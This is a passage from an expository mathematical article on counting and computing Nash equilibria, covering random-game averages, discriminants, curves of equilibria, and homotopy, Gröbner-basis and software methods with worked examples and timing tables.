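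With three players and two strategies, the equation is quadratic. It has exactly one positive root when β₀ and β₂ have opposite signs, which happens in half of all games. The average number of internal equilibria is 0.77, so about 13% of games must have two and about 37% must have none.

With two strategies and a large number n of players, a random game has about √((n − 1)/2) internal equilibria on average, while the maximum is n − 1. The probability of reaching the maximum cannot exceed the average divided by the maximum, so it becomes very small as n grows. With ten players and four strategies, fewer than 1% of random games have the maximum of 729 internal equilibria.

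Han, Traulsen and Gokhale also showed that, with two strategies, an internal equilibrium of a random game is stable with probability 1/2. The average number of stable internal equilibria is therefore half the average in the table.

### Pure equilibria

The average number of pure equilibria is exactly 1 in every format. In a given pure profile, player i's strategy is the best of their dᵢ strategies against the other players' strategies with probability 1/dᵢ. The profile is therefore an equilibrium with probability 1/(d₁d₂···dₙ), and multiplying by the number of profiles, d₁d₂···dₙ, gives 1. This requires only that the payoffs be drawn independently from a continuous distribution, which need not be normal.

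As the number of players or strategies grows, the number of pure equilibria in a random game approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) traces this result to Rinott and Scarsini. About 37% of large random games have no pure equilibrium, 37% have one, and 18% have two. Nearly all of the 3 × 10¹¹ equilibria in the two-player example are therefore mixed.

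Pure equilibria are more common in a random symmetric two-player game than in one without symmetry. Stanford showed in *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (1996) that the chance of at least one pure equilibrium in a symmetric game approaches 78% as the number of strategies grows.

Ties between payoffs also add pure equilibria. In *On the number of pure Nash equilibria in random n-person games*, Kultti, Salonen and Vartiainen (2010) draw payoffs from a finite set of equally likely values. If there are as many values as each player has strategies, the average number of pure equilibria in large games with n players is about 1.58ⁿ, or 2.5 for two players and 4.0 for three.

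### Other ways to draw the payoffs

All of these averages are for payoff distributions that mathematicians chose partly because they make the calculations possible. Ickstadt and colleagues note that the exponential average for two players depends on the assumed payoff distribution.

One assumption is that the players' payoffs are independent. Roberts compares this case with two extremes, zero-sum games and games in which both players always receive the same payoff. He draws the payoffs for both extremes from the Cauchy distribution, which produces very large values more often than the normal distribution and leads to simple exact formulas.

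| Relation between payoffs | Average equilibria, 2 strategies each | Average equilibria, 100 strategies each | Average pure equilibria, 100 strategies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 | 1 | almost 0 |
| Independent | 1.25 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| Identical | 1.67 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 50 |

The number of equilibria also depends on the shape of the payoff distribution. Suppose payoffs vary so widely that the largest of any hundred is usually much larger than the rest. Against a mixture, a player's best strategy is then almost always a best reply to one of the pure strategies in it. Equilibria therefore correspond to cycles in which each strategy is the best reply to the one before, and to combinations of such cycles. With 100 strategies per player, there are only about nine equilibria on average, even if all the payoffs are independent.

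Games of economic interest need not resemble any of these random games. Their payoffs usually follow a pattern, which can raise or lower the number of equilibria. The five-player volunteer's dilemma has 31 equilibria, about four times the average for its format. A game of the same format has only one equilibrium if each player has a strategy that is better than their other one, whatever the other players do.

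## Games with repeated or infinitely many solutions

Randomly drawn payoffs almost always produce a generic game, so the averages in the previous section do not reflect nongeneric games. In a nongeneric game, two solutions of the indifference equations may merge, a solution may go to infinity, or the solutions may fill a whole curve. The number of distinct solutions is then no longer c(d).

With two players, the equations are linear, so a solution can go to infinity or be replaced by infinitely many solutions, but two solutions cannot merge. With three or more players, a single condition on the payoffs is enough to make two solutions merge.

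### The Nash discriminant

The Nash discriminant is a polynomial in the payoffs that is zero when two solutions merge. For format (2,2,2), we can derive it by eliminating two of the three unknowns.

Player 1's equation is linear in q, so we can write it as A₀ + A₁q = 0, where A₀ and A₁ are linear expressions in r. In the same way, player 2's equation is B₀ + B₁p = 0. These give q = −A₀/A₁ and p = −B₀/B₁. Player 3's equation has the form C₀ + C₁p + C₂q + C₃pq = 0, where the C's are numbers. Substituting for p and q and multiplying by A₁B₁ gives

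C₀A₁B₁ − C₁A₁B₀ − C₂A₀B₁ + C₃A₀B₀ = 0.

This is a quadratic in r, αr² + βr + γ = 0, and its two roots are equal when the Nash discriminant, β² − 4αγ, is zero. Each term of α, β and γ is a product of three numbers, one from each player's equation, so the discriminant has degree 6 in the payoffs.

In the running example, the quadratic 288r² − 168r + 24 = 0 has roots 1/4 and 1/3 and discriminant 576. The Jacobian determinants at the two totally mixed equilibria were −24 and 24, and the square of each is 576. The discriminant equals the square of the Jacobian determinant at a solution in every game of this format. This is because the slope of a quadratic at a root is plus or minus the square root of its discriminant, and in these games the slope is also minus the Jacobian determinant. Two solutions therefore merge exactly when the Jacobian determinant at the solution is zero.

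Abo and colleagues prove that the discriminant does not factor. They also write it, up to sign, as the determinant of a 6×6 matrix that they trace to Emiris and Vidunas. The matrix has a row and a column for each pure strategy. The entry for two strategies of different players is the third player's payoff difference when those two strategies meet, and the entry for two strategies of the same player is 0. In the running example, with 1a for player 1's first strategy, 1b for the second, and so on, the matrix is

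| | 1a | 1b | 2a | 2b | 3a | 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0 | 0 | 12 | −6 | 8 | −4 |
| 1b | 0 | 0 | −6 | 2 | −8 | 4 |
| 2a | 12 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | −3 |
| 2b | −6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −9 | 3 |
| 3a | 8 | −8 | 9 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3b | −4 | 4 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Its determinant is −576.

If the determinant is zero, we can give the six strategies weights, not all zero, so that the weighted sum of every row is zero. Let A, B and C be the three players' payoff differences, calculated with these weights in place of probabilities. Multiplying player 1's two rows by player 1's weights and adding them gives B + C = 0. Doing the same for players 2 and 3 gives A + C = 0 and A + B = 0, so all three differences are zero and the weights solve the indifference equations. Emiris and Vidunas showed that this is the repeated solution.

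### Crossing the discriminant

In format (2,2,2), a game has two real solutions when the discriminant is positive and none when it is negative. If the payoffs change gradually and the discriminant goes from positive to negative, the two real solutions meet and become a complex conjugate pair, as they did at c = 1/4 in the earlier family of games. The reverse happens when the discriminant goes from negative to positive.

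In larger games the other solutions move only slightly at such a crossing, and because non-real solutions come in pairs, the number of real solutions changes by two. Abo and colleagues use this to prove that, with three or more players and a balanced format, the games with repeated solutions form a set with one dimension fewer than the space of all games. They construct one game whose solutions are all real and another in which at least two are not. Every continuous path of games from one to the other must pass through a game with a repeated solution. A set with two dimensions fewer than the space would not block every path, just as a point does not divide a plane.

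The degree of the discriminant grows quickly with the number of players. Pratt, Sodomaco and Sturmfels (2026), in *Multigraded Hurwitz forms*, found that for four players with two strategies each, the discriminant has degree 20 in each player's payoffs, or 80 in total. For other formats they give an upper bound, which they conjecture is exact. The bound on the total degree is 750 for five players with two strategies each and 144 for format (3,3,3).

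A repeated solution can be a valid equilibrium. In a game of format (2,2,3) from Abo and colleagues, player 3's two indifference equations are

3pq − p − q = 0

3p + 3q − 4 = 0.

Player 3's equations give p + q = 4/3 and pq = 4/9, so p and q are the roots of t² − (4/3)t + 4/9 = (t − 2/3)², and both equal 2/3. The equations of players 1 and 2 are linear in player 3's probabilities, which must be 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. A generic game of this format has two candidates for a totally mixed equilibrium, but here they coincide in a single equilibrium of multiplicity 2. Whether they coincide depends only on player 3's payoffs, because player 3's equations alone determine p and q.

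### Curves of equilibria

Abo and colleagues also give a game of format (2,2,2) with infinitely many totally mixed equilibria. Its indifference equations are

2q + 3r − 5qr − 2 = 0

3p + 2r − 2pr − 2 = 0

5p + 6q − 11pq − 2 = 0.

The last two give r and q in terms of p:

r = (2 − 3p)/(2 − 2p) and q = (2 − 5p)/(6 − 11p).

After we substitute for q and r, the first equation holds for every p, though we would expect it to fix p. The equation can be written as q(2 − 5r) + (3r − 2) = 0. The substitution turns the first term into −(2 − 5p)/(2 − 2p) and the second into (2 − 5p)/(2 − 2p), which cancel.

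All three probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 when p is between 0 and 2/5. For example, (1/5, 5/19, 7/8) and (1/3, 1/7, 3/4) are both totally mixed equilibria. The curve runs from (0, 1/3, 1) on an edge of the cube of strategy profiles to (2/5, 0, 2/3) on a face. It then leaves the cube and touches it again at (2/3, 1, 0).

Almost any change in the payoffs destroys this curve. Suppose player 3's first strategy earns a small amount ε more, whatever the others do. The first two equations still require 5p + 6q − 11pq − 2 to be zero, but player 3 is now indifferent only when this expression equals −ε, so no totally mixed equilibrium remains. If the expected extra payoff is instead ε(p − 1/5), only the equilibrium with p = 1/5 remains. We can keep any one point of the curve in this way.

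Eliminating p and q from this game gives a quadratic in r whose three coefficients are all zero. Needing three such conditions is typical, since according to Abo and colleagues, the largest families of (2,2,2) games with infinitely many solutions have three dimensions fewer than the set of all (2,2,2) games. There are seven such families. The solutions form a cubic curve in one family, as in this game, a conic in three, and a straight line in the other three.

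Another of their examples shows how easily such coincidences arise. Players 2 and 3 each decide whether to bet on what player 1 will do. A bet loses 1 if player 1 uses the first strategy and wins 1 if player 1 uses the second. Both are therefore indifferent when p = 1/2, and their two equations impose the same condition. Player 1 is indifferent when

r = (4 − q)/(6 − 2q),

where q and r are the probabilities that players 2 and 3 bet. As q goes from 0 to 1, r goes from 2/3 to 3/4, so every q between 0 and 1 gives a totally mixed equilibrium. If player 3's winning bet pays 1.01 instead of 1, player 3 is indifferent only at p ≈ 0.502, while player 2 still needs p = 1/2. The game then has no totally mixed equilibrium.

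### The Nash resultant

A generic game of an unbalanced format has no totally mixed equilibrium because one player has too many indifference equations. The Nash resultant is a polynomial in the payoffs that is zero for the exceptions. In format (2,3), player 2 has two equations in p alone, s₁p + t₁ = 0 and s₂p + t₂ = 0. For generic values of the other coefficients, they have a common solution exactly when s₁t₂ − s₂t₁ = 0. The left side of this equation is the Nash resultant for the format and has degree 2 in the payoffs.

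In format (2,2,4), player 3 has three equations in p and q. They are linear in the products w₁ = pq, w₂ = p(1−q), w₃ = (1−p)q and w₄ = (1−p)(1−q). If we treat these products as separate unknowns, the equations generically determine them up to a common factor, and each wᵢ is then, up to sign, a 3×3 determinant of payoff differences. These values come from probabilities p and q only if w₁w₄ = w₂w₃. Since each wᵢ has degree 3 in the payoffs, this condition has degree 6. Abo and colleagues write it as a 6×6 determinant, which expands to 960 terms in player 3's 16 payoffs.

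For example, suppose player 3 has four strategies, with average payoffs p − 1/2, q − 1/2, pq − k and 0. Player 3 is indifferent among them only if p = q = 1/2 and k = 1/4.

An exceptional game of this format usually has infinitely many solutions. Once p and q have their required values, players 1 and 2 give only one equation each for player 3's three free probabilities. In the example with k = 1/4, suppose player 1 is indifferent when player 3's first two strategies are equally likely, and player 2 is indifferent when the last two are. Player 3 can then use the probabilities t, t, 1/2 − t and 1/2 − t for any t between 0 and 1/2, and each choice of t gives a totally mixed equilibrium.

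### Equilibria can form any algebraic shape

In larger games, the set of totally mixed equilibria can be far more complicated than a curve. Datta proved in *Universality Of Nash Equilibria* that every real algebraic variety (the set of real solutions to a system of polynomial equations) is isomorphic to the set of totally mixed equilibria of both some three-player game and some game in which every player has two strategies.

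The main obstacle is that indifference equations cannot contain powers such as x². With two strategies per player, the solution is to give another player a copy of x. Take the circle

x² + y² − x − y + 7/16 = 0,

which has centre (1/2, 1/2) and radius 1/4. Five players are enough. Let their first-strategy probabilities be x, x′, y, y′ and w, and give them these equations:

| Player | Probability | Indifference equation |
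|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y − y′ = 0 |
| 2 | x′ | w − 1/2 = 0 |
| 3 | y | x − x′ = 0 |
| 4 | y′ | w − 1/2 = 0 |
| 5 | w | xx′ + yy′ − x − y + 7/16 = 0 |

Each player's equation omits that player's own probability and contains no powers, so some choice of payoffs produces these equations. Players 1 and 3 are indifferent only if the copies equal the originals, and player 5's equation then becomes the equation of the circle. The game's totally mixed equilibria therefore correspond one-to-one to the points of the circle.

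With three players, the construction breaks a polynomial into steps. For instance,

ax³ + bx² + cx + d = ((ax + b)x + c)x + d,

so we can replace ax³ + bx² + cx + d = 0 with

u = ax + b, v = ux + c, vx + d = 0.

Here x is a probability of player 1, and u and v are probabilities of player 2, after shifting and rescaling to keep them in range. Each equation multiplies x by at most one of player 2's probabilities, so all three can be indifference equations of player 3. The general construction uses format (3,8,9) for a circle.

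Datta's construction needs fewer strategies for a polynomial in one unknown. If the degree is an even number 2e, a game of format (2, e + 1, e + 1) has one totally mixed equilibrium for each distinct root between 0 and 1, and player 1 plays the first strategy with probability equal to that root. A generic game of this format has exactly 2e candidates, so fewer strategies would not be enough. With format (2, 6, 6), we can choose any ten numbers between 0 and 1 and find a game in which player 1's first-strategy probabilities at the totally mixed equilibria are exactly those ten numbers.

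Two sets are isomorphic if there is a one-to-one correspondence between them that is continuous in both directions and can be described by polynomial equations and inequalities. Such a correspondence preserves the number of separate pieces and the holes in them, but not lengths or angles. The construction needs this flexibility because it has to fit unbounded varieties, such as lines and parabolas, into the range of probabilities from 0 to 1.

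Datta's construction can also add dimensions to the set. It may leave some of a player's probabilities with no equation to fix them, so a circle might become a circle times an interval, which is a cylinder. The construction avoids this when the variety is defined by no more equations than unknowns.

By a theorem of Nash (1952) and Tognoli (1973), every compact smooth manifold has the same shape as some real algebraic variety. Up to thickening, the totally mixed equilibria of a game can therefore form a sphere or the surface of a doughnut with any number of holes.

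### Solutions that must meet a constraint

In *Nash Loci*, Sodomaco and Weigert (2026) study the games with at least one solution that satisfies a given constraint on the players' strategies. They call this set, together with its limits, a Nash locus. In a balanced format, each independent condition on the strategies gives one independent condition on the payoffs.

In rock, paper, scissors, both players use the same mixture at equilibrium, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Each player has two free probabilities, so requiring equal mixtures imposes two conditions. Among two-player games with three strategies each, the set of games with such a solution therefore has two fewer dimensions than the full set.

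For format (2,2,2), Sodomaco and Weigert work out the condition for a solution with p = 0. At p = 0, player 2's equation contains only r and player 3's contains only q, so they determine r and q. Player 1's equation must also hold at those values, which gives a polynomial equation of degree 3 in the payoffs, with degree 1 in each player's payoffs.

This polynomial is zero when a solution leaves the valid range because p passes through 0. In the earlier family of games with cost c, this polynomial is c and the Nash discriminant is 1 − 4c. Their zeros, 0 and 1/4, are the ends of the interval of c in which the game has two totally mixed equilibria. More generally, if the payoffs change gradually, the number of totally mixed equilibria can change only when solutions merge or some probability reaches 0 or 1.

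### Why ties are common

In many games, the rules create ties between payoffs. The clearest cases are extensive-form games, in which players move in sequence along the branches of a tree. A famous example is Selten's Horse, which Reinhard Selten published in 1975. Player 1 moves down or across. If player 1 moves across, player 2 then moves down or across, and the game ends if player 2 moves across. If either player moves down, player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which of them did.

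| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Player 3 plays left | Player 3 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| down, down | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| down, across | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| across, down | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| across, across | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The tree has only five outcomes, so the table's 24 payoffs come from 15 numbers. The rows for "down, down" and "down, across" are the same because player 2 never gets to move. The two entries in the last row are the same because player 3 never gets to move. These ties remain even if we choose the payoffs for the five outcomes at random.

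If p and q are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 move down, and r is the probability that player 3 plays left, the indifference equations are

q + 3r − 4qr − 1 = 0

(1 − p)(4r − 1) = 0

2p − (1 − p)q = 0.

The equations have no finite solution. If p = 1, the third equation becomes 2 = 0, and if r = 1/4, the first becomes −1/4 = 0. The two solutions that a generic game would have are both at the same point at infinity, where p = 1, r = 1/4 and q is infinite. One solution is always at infinity because of the structure of the tree. The other is there because players 1 and 2 receive equal payoffs whenever player 1 moves across.

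The game has no totally mixed equilibrium, but it has infinitely many others. They form two line segments:

- Player 1 moves down, player 3 plays left, and player 2 would move down with any probability from 0 to 2/3.
- Players 1 and 2 both move across, and player 3 would play left with any probability from 0 to 1/4.

On each segment, the player who never gets to move can mix in any way that gives the others no reason to change their choices. The segments remain after any small change in the payoffs of the five outcomes, because a player whose choice never comes up still has no reason to prefer one option over another.

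The equilibria on the first segment are also questionable as predictions. They require player 2 to plan to move across at least a third of the time. But if player 2 got to move, moving down would earn 4 against player 3's strategy, and moving across only 1.

Ties also arise when each player interacts with only a few others. In the games Datta constructs with two strategies per player, the payoffs of many players depend on only two or three others, which makes the games exceptional. She notes that the same pattern occurs naturally wherever players interact locally.

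## Finding all equilibria by solving the equations

A computer can find every equilibrium of a generic game by treating each combination of supports as a separate problem. For each combination, it takes these steps:

1. Write the indifference equations of the smaller game that contains only the strategies in use.
2. Find all the complex solutions.
3. Discard the solutions that are not admissible.
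4. Discard any solution in which an unused strategy would earn its player more.

People who solve a game by hand usually work the same way, as Turocy points out.

The second step takes most of the time, and most of the solutions it finds are not equilibria. But the number of complex solutions is the same for every generic game of a given format, and we can calculate it in advance. If we searched only for real solutions, we would not know how many to expect, because their number varies from game to game.

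We could instead build the inequalities into the equations. Datta replaces every probability and every shortfall with the square of a new unknown, so that every real solution is an equilibrium. But this makes the system larger and produces many copies of each equilibrium. In a game of format (2,2,2), one equilibrium can appear 64 times, once for each choice of signs for six square roots. We also still have to separate the real solutions from the complex ones.

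### Ruling out supports

The number of combinations of supports is the product of 2^dᵢ − 1 over the players, which is 27 for format (2,2,2) and 6,561 for eight players with two strategies each. Many of these combinations can be ruled out without solving equations. In the running example, if players 2 and 3 use only their first strategies, player 1 earns 9 from the first strategy and 0 from the second, so player 1 cannot use the second in equilibrium, either alone or in a mixture. This rules out two combinations. The output that Turocy printed in 2016 shows that similar comparisons leave only 11 of the 27: the four pure equilibria, the six combinations in which exactly two players mix, and the one in which all three do.

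Turocy's 2007 program makes these comparisons while it builds the supports, deciding one strategy at a time whether to include it. If an included strategy earns less than some alternative, whatever the opponents play from the strategies still open to them, the program drops every combination consistent with the decisions made so far.

Knowledge of a particular game can save far more. Turocy describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which four players each chose one of 21 levels of demand for a shared resource. The game has about 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations of supports. But each player's payoff rose and then fell as their own demand increased, so a player could be indifferent only between two neighbouring levels. That left 20 mixed supports per player instead of more than two million. The search found no equilibrium in which anyone randomises, and Chen and colleagues later proved that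 none exists.

### Following a solution step by step

Homotopy continuation is the numerical version of the deformation used to prove Bézout's bound. A computer follows each solution from the start system to the target system in small steps, at each step predicting the next point and then correcting it.

The earlier family of games with cost c gives a small example. Its candidate equilibria satisfy x² − x + c = 0, where x is player 1's probability of using the first strategy. At c = 0.1875 one solution is x = 0.25, and we want to follow it as c increases to 0.24.

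Differentiating the equation shows that x changes at the rate 1/(1 − 2x) as c rises, which is 2 at the starting point. If we raise c by 0.0225, to 0.21, we predict that x rises by 0.045, to 0.295. We correct this prediction with Newton's method, which subtracts from x the value of the polynomial divided by its slope. One correction gives 0.29994 and a second gives 0.30000, which is the exact solution to five decimal places.

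From there the rate is 2.5, so at c = 0.24 we predict 0.375. Two corrections give 0.3975 and then 0.39997, close to the exact solution of 0.4. The first prediction missed by 0.005 and the second by 0.025, because the path bends more sharply as it approaches c = 0.25, where the two solutions meet. Programs take shorter steps where the corrections become large. With several unknowns, the Jacobian matrix replaces the slope, and each prediction or correction requires solving a system of linear equations.

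A convenient starting point for solving a game is another game of the same format whose indifference equations are products of linear factors. Its solutions come from the card deals described earlier. Deleting strategies from such a game leaves another game with factored equations, so one factored game provides starting points for every combination of supports. Datta suggests keeping a library of such games with their solutions, because they need to be prepared only once per format.

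Datta followed the ten solutions of her factored (3,3,3) game to a second system of the same format. All ten were real at the start, but only two were real at the end, and neither was admissible, so the second game has no totally mixed equilibrium. A program that uses this method must also follow complex solutions, because they can become real. If it followed the same paths backwards from the second game but dropped the eight complex solutions, it would miss eight of the first game's ten real solutions.

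Each path is independent of the others, so different processors can follow different paths.

### Why the number of paths matters

For a (3,3,3) game, a start system built on the Bézout number has 64 solutions, so the computer follows 64 paths. A generic game of this format has ten candidates, and the other 54 paths go to infinity.

The start system contains terms, such as squares, that the game's equations lack. As those terms fade, some solutions grow without limit, as one root of εx² + x − 1 = 0 does when ε shrinks to zero. A program has to follow the path of each such solution until it detects that the path diverges, and then discard it.

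A factored game has only the terms that the target game has, so there are ten solutions at the start, at the end and at almost every point between. The computer follows ten paths, and each leads to a solution of the target game. Over all the supports of a generic (3,3,3) game, the paths total 1,117 with Bézout numbers and 271 with exact counts, counting one path for each system that is linear or has no equations.

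For other kinds of equations, a program can get a start system from the mixed volume. It cuts the sum of the Newton polytopes into cells and keeps those formed from one edge of each polytope. For format (2,2,2), the sum is a cube with sides of length 2, which divides into eight unit cubes. Two of these are formed from one edge of each player's square, and each gives one starting solution. Finding the cells is usually the hardest part of the method, and the factored games make this step unnecessary.

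*Solving polynomial systems via homotopy continuation and monodromy* reports single-thread timings for three large benchmark systems. The first two have far fewer solutions than their Bézout numbers, and the third has almost as many.

| System | Bézout number | Mixed volume | Fastest solver in the test | Solvers that start from the Bézout number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cyclic-10 | 3,628,800 | 35,940 | 62 seconds | more than a day |
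| cyclic-11 | 39,916,800 | 184,756 | 410 seconds | more than a day |
| noon-10 | 59,049 | 59,029 | 120 seconds | similar to the other solvers |

If nine players have two strategies each, the game has 133,496 candidates for a totally mixed equilibrium, fewer than the number of solutions of cyclic-11. The game's paths would probably take longer to follow, though, because each of its equations has 256 terms.

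### Checking that no solution is missing

If a step is too long, the correction can land on a neighbouring path. Two paths then end at the same solution, and we miss another. When we know that a generic game has ten candidates and we find only nine, we can tell that there was a mistake and repeat the calculation with shorter steps.

The known count is even more useful for a method that starts from a single solution. We choose any values for the probabilities, then find payoffs for which those values solve the equations. This is easy because the equations are linear in the payoffs. Next we gradually change the payoffs, through complex values, and bring them back to their starting values. The set of solutions is then the same as before, but the solution we followed may have moved to a different one.

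The equation x² − x + c = 0 has roots (1 ± √(1 − 4c))/2. When c goes once around a small circle centred on 1/4, starting and ending at 3/16, 1 − 4c makes one full turn around 0, so its square root makes half a turn and changes sign. The root that starts at 1/4 therefore ends at 3/4, which gives us the second solution. Mathematicians call this effect monodromy.

If we know the number of solutions, we can stop once we have found them all. Otherwise, we have to guess that we have them all when a series of loops turns up nothing new. In one run on noon-10, the monodromy program found 59,001 solutions. Without the known total of 59,029, we could not have told that 28 were missing. A second run, with more loops available, found all 59,029.

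Even a list of the right length consists of approximations. Stephen Smale's alpha theory provides a test that proves, from calculations at one approximate solution, that Newton's method converges from there to a true solution. It also gives a bound on the distance. For a quadratic f, we calculate

β = |f/f′| and γ = |f″/(2f′)|

at the approximate root. If βγ is less than about 0.157, there is a true root within 2β.

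In the running example, p satisfies 10p² − 9p + 2 = 0. At the rough estimate p = 0.41, β is 0.01125 and γ is 12.5, so βγ is about 0.141 and the test succeeds. A true root therefore lies within 0.0225 of 0.41. This root is real, because Newton's method produces only real numbers when the starting point and coefficients are real, and it lies between 0 and 1, so it is a valid probability.

The paper on the monodromy program applies a test of this kind to the ten solutions of a (3,3,3) game, using exact fractions. This format allows at most ten solutions, so ten different certified solutions make a provably complete list. The test works only for solutions of multiplicity 1, so it cannot certify a double equilibrium.

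### Gröbner bases

We can also solve the equations exactly, without following paths, by computing a Gröbner basis. This is a new set of equations with the same solutions, arranged so that we can solve for one unknown at a time.

To find a Gröbner basis, we first rank the terms. We then combine pairs of equations so that their leading terms cancel, and simplify the result using the equations we already have. If anything other than 0 = 0 remains, we add it to the list of equations. The process ends after finitely many steps.

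The family of games with cost c has the equations

x₂x₃ − c = 0

x₁ − x₃ = 0

x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0.

We multiply the third equation by x₃ and subtract it from the first, which cancels x₂x₃ and leaves x₃ − x₁x₃ − c = 0. Since x₃ = x₁ by the second equation, this becomes x₁² − x₁ + c = 0. The Gröbner basis consists of this quadratic together with x₃ = x₁ and x₂ = 1 − x₁. We solve the quadratic for x₁ and then use the two linear equations to find the other probabilities.

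The calculation treats c as a symbol, so it solves every game in the family at once. Datta did the same for all games of format (2,2,2), with symbols for the 12 payoff differences. That calculation also ends in a quadratic in one unknown, whose three coefficients have 16, 12 and 4 terms.

Gröbner bases are less suitable for solving one large game numerically. Computing the final polynomial takes many multiplications and divisions, and each can add a rounding error. An error in that polynomial's coefficients changes its roots, and substituting a wrong root into the next equation makes the next probability even less accurate. According to Datta, the developers of Gambit wrote code for Gröbner bases and then abandoned it because it was numerically unstable. Exact fractions avoid rounding errors but can become extremely long.

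### Geometric resolutions

A geometric resolution describes all the solutions with one polynomial P(t) and a formula for each unknown. We choose a combination of the unknowns that has a different value at every solution, and those values are the roots of P. Each unknown equals another polynomial in t divided by P′(t), the derivative of P.

In the running example, p itself has different values at the two solutions, so we can take t = p. The geometric resolution is

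P(t) = t² − 0.9t + 0.2

p = (0.9t − 0.4)/(2t − 0.9)

q = (0.9t − 0.41)/(2t − 0.9)

r = (7t/12 − 4/15)/(2t − 0.9).

The root t = 0.4 gives (2/5, 1/2, 1/3), and t = 0.5 gives (1/2, 2/5, 1/4).

This form reduces the test for admissible solutions to a question about the signs of polynomials at the roots of P. Jeronimo and colleagues answer it with a theorem of Charles Hermite, which does not require finding the roots. For a quadratic P and another polynomial g, we form the matrix

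| | |
|---|---|
| sum of g(t) | sum of t·g(t) |
| sum of t·g(t) | sum of t²·g(t) |

where each sum runs over the roots of P. The number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones equals the number of real roots where g is positive minus the number where it is negative.

We calculate the sums from the coefficients of P. The roots add up to 0.9 and multiply to 0.2, so their squares add up to 0.81 − 0.4 = 0.41. For g = 1, the matrix has rows (2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.41). Its determinant is 0.01 and its first entry is positive, so both eigenvalues are positive and both roots are real. The determinant is 0.002 for g = t and 0.003 for g = 1 − t, and the first entries are again positive, so both roots lie between 0 and 1. Applying the same test to q and r proves that the game has two totally mixed equilibria.

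Jeronimo and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find a geometric resolution for a generic game in a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in the number of players, the number of strategies and c(d), the number of candidates. The payoffs remain symbols, so one calculation covers every generic game of the format. They also show how to derive D·c(d) + 1 polynomials in the payoffs. If these have the right signs, every candidate is a totally mixed equilibrium. Format (2,2,2) has seven such polynomials, and a game has two totally mixed equilibria if one of them is nonzero and the other six are positive.

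A running time that is polynomial in the number of candidates can still be enormous. For n players with two strategies each, the number of candidates is the number of derangements, close to n!/e, and the bound of Jeronimo and colleagues contains the cube of this number. Going from ten players to eleven multiplies the number by 11 and its cube by 1,331.

The number of candidates also grows faster than the size of the game's description. A game with 20 players and two strategies each has about 21 million payoffs, which a computer can easily store, but about 9 × 10¹⁷ candidates. This growth affects any method that lists every candidate, however quickly it finds each one.

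### Run times in 2007

In 2003, Datta compared methods for finding totally mixed equilibria. According to Turocy, she found that PHCpack, Jan Verschelde's program for homotopy continuation, outperformed the existing methods based on Gröbner bases. Turocy then combined PHCpack with Gambit to find equilibria with any support, and in 2007 he tested the combination on games with random payoffs. The times are from a desktop computer with one 2.8 GHz processor, and all the figures are averages.

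| Format | Combinations of supports solved | Equilibria | Rejected solutions | Time to solve the equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2,2) | 3 of 27 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.02 seconds |
| (2,2,2,2) | 13 of 81 | 3.9 | 22 | 0.28 seconds |
| five players, two strategies each | 55 of 243 | 7.3 | 196 | 4.1 seconds |
| six players, two strategies each | 224 of 729 | 16 | 1,560 | 82 seconds |
| seven players, two strategies each | 866 of 2,187 | 34 | 12,538 | 31 minutes |
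| eight players, two strategies each | 3,123 of 6,561 | 78 | 106,185 | 14 hours |
| (3,3,3) | 55 of 343 | 4.7 | 112 | 1.5 seconds |
| (4,4,4) | 910 of 3,375 | 12 | 3,470 | 109 seconds |
| (5,5,5) | 12,617 of 29,791 | 28 | 94,374 | 1.8 hours |
| (3,3,3,3) | 805 of 2,401 | 18 | 6,102 | 5.3 minutes |

With eight players, fewer than one solution in a thousand was an equilibrium. Ruling out supports in advance removed more than half of the combinations but helped little, because the combinations removed were mostly those in which few players mix, and these have few solutions. The program still found about 97% of the 109,601 candidates that such a game has in total.

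The number of solutions grew about eightfold with each additional player. The total time grew even faster, because the time per solution rose from about 0.02 seconds with five players to about 0.48 seconds with eight.

Games with more structure can be easier to solve. Turocy also tested games in which each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 5, pays 2 per unit of effort, and receives 3 times the lowest level that anyone chose. With three players, the program had to consider only 2,677 combinations of supports and finished in 1,590 seconds, about a quarter of the average time for a random game of the same format.

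### Software today

Gambit still includes a program for finding all equilibria, called enumpoly. It lists the supports as described above, then searches each for totally mixed equilibria by dividing the space of mixed strategies into smaller and smaller pieces. In 2016 it was the only method in Gambit designed to find every equilibrium. When Turocy tried it on the running example, it found the seven equilibria with smaller supports but stalled on the full support, where the other two are. Current users can instead install PHCpack separately and have Gambit pass the equations to it, as Gambit's *Using external programs to compute Nash equilibria* describes.

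Games with infinitely many equilibria remain difficult. According to Gambit's documentation, enumpoly fails on degenerate systems. The program labels the supports of these systems "singular", and they may contain whole curves of equilibria. For Selten's Horse, whose equilibria form two line segments, the program prints two lines of output per segment. One gives an endpoint, and the other omits the strategy of the player who never gets to move.

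Portakal used HomotopyContinuation.jl, a package for the programming language Julia, to solve a (3,3,3) game. She kept the three expected payoffs as unknowns and multiplied each indifference condition by the corresponding probability, which gave 12 equations with a Bézout number of 3⁹ = 19,683. She asked only for solutions without zeros, so the package built a start system from the mixed volume and followed ten paths to the ten candidates described earlier. Only one of them is an equilibrium. She then converted its decimals to fractions such as 1/7 and 3/8 and found that they satisfied all 12 equations exactly. This check works only when the probabilities are rational, which is unusual in games with three or more players.

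The 2025 package by Connelly and colleagues works within Macaulay2, a program for exact algebra. It writes the equations for a game, generates random games and calculates the number of candidates, which a numerical solver needs. It can also identify repeated solutions, such as the double equilibrium at e = 0 in the family of games described earlier. For that game, Macaulay2 computes that the system has dimension 0 and degree 2, which means it has finitely many solutions, two when counted with multiplicity. The only solution is the even mixture (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), so it counts twice. Such a point is difficult for a numerical solver because the Jacobian matrix there has determinant 0, which makes Newton's method converge slowly.

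### Searching only for real solutions

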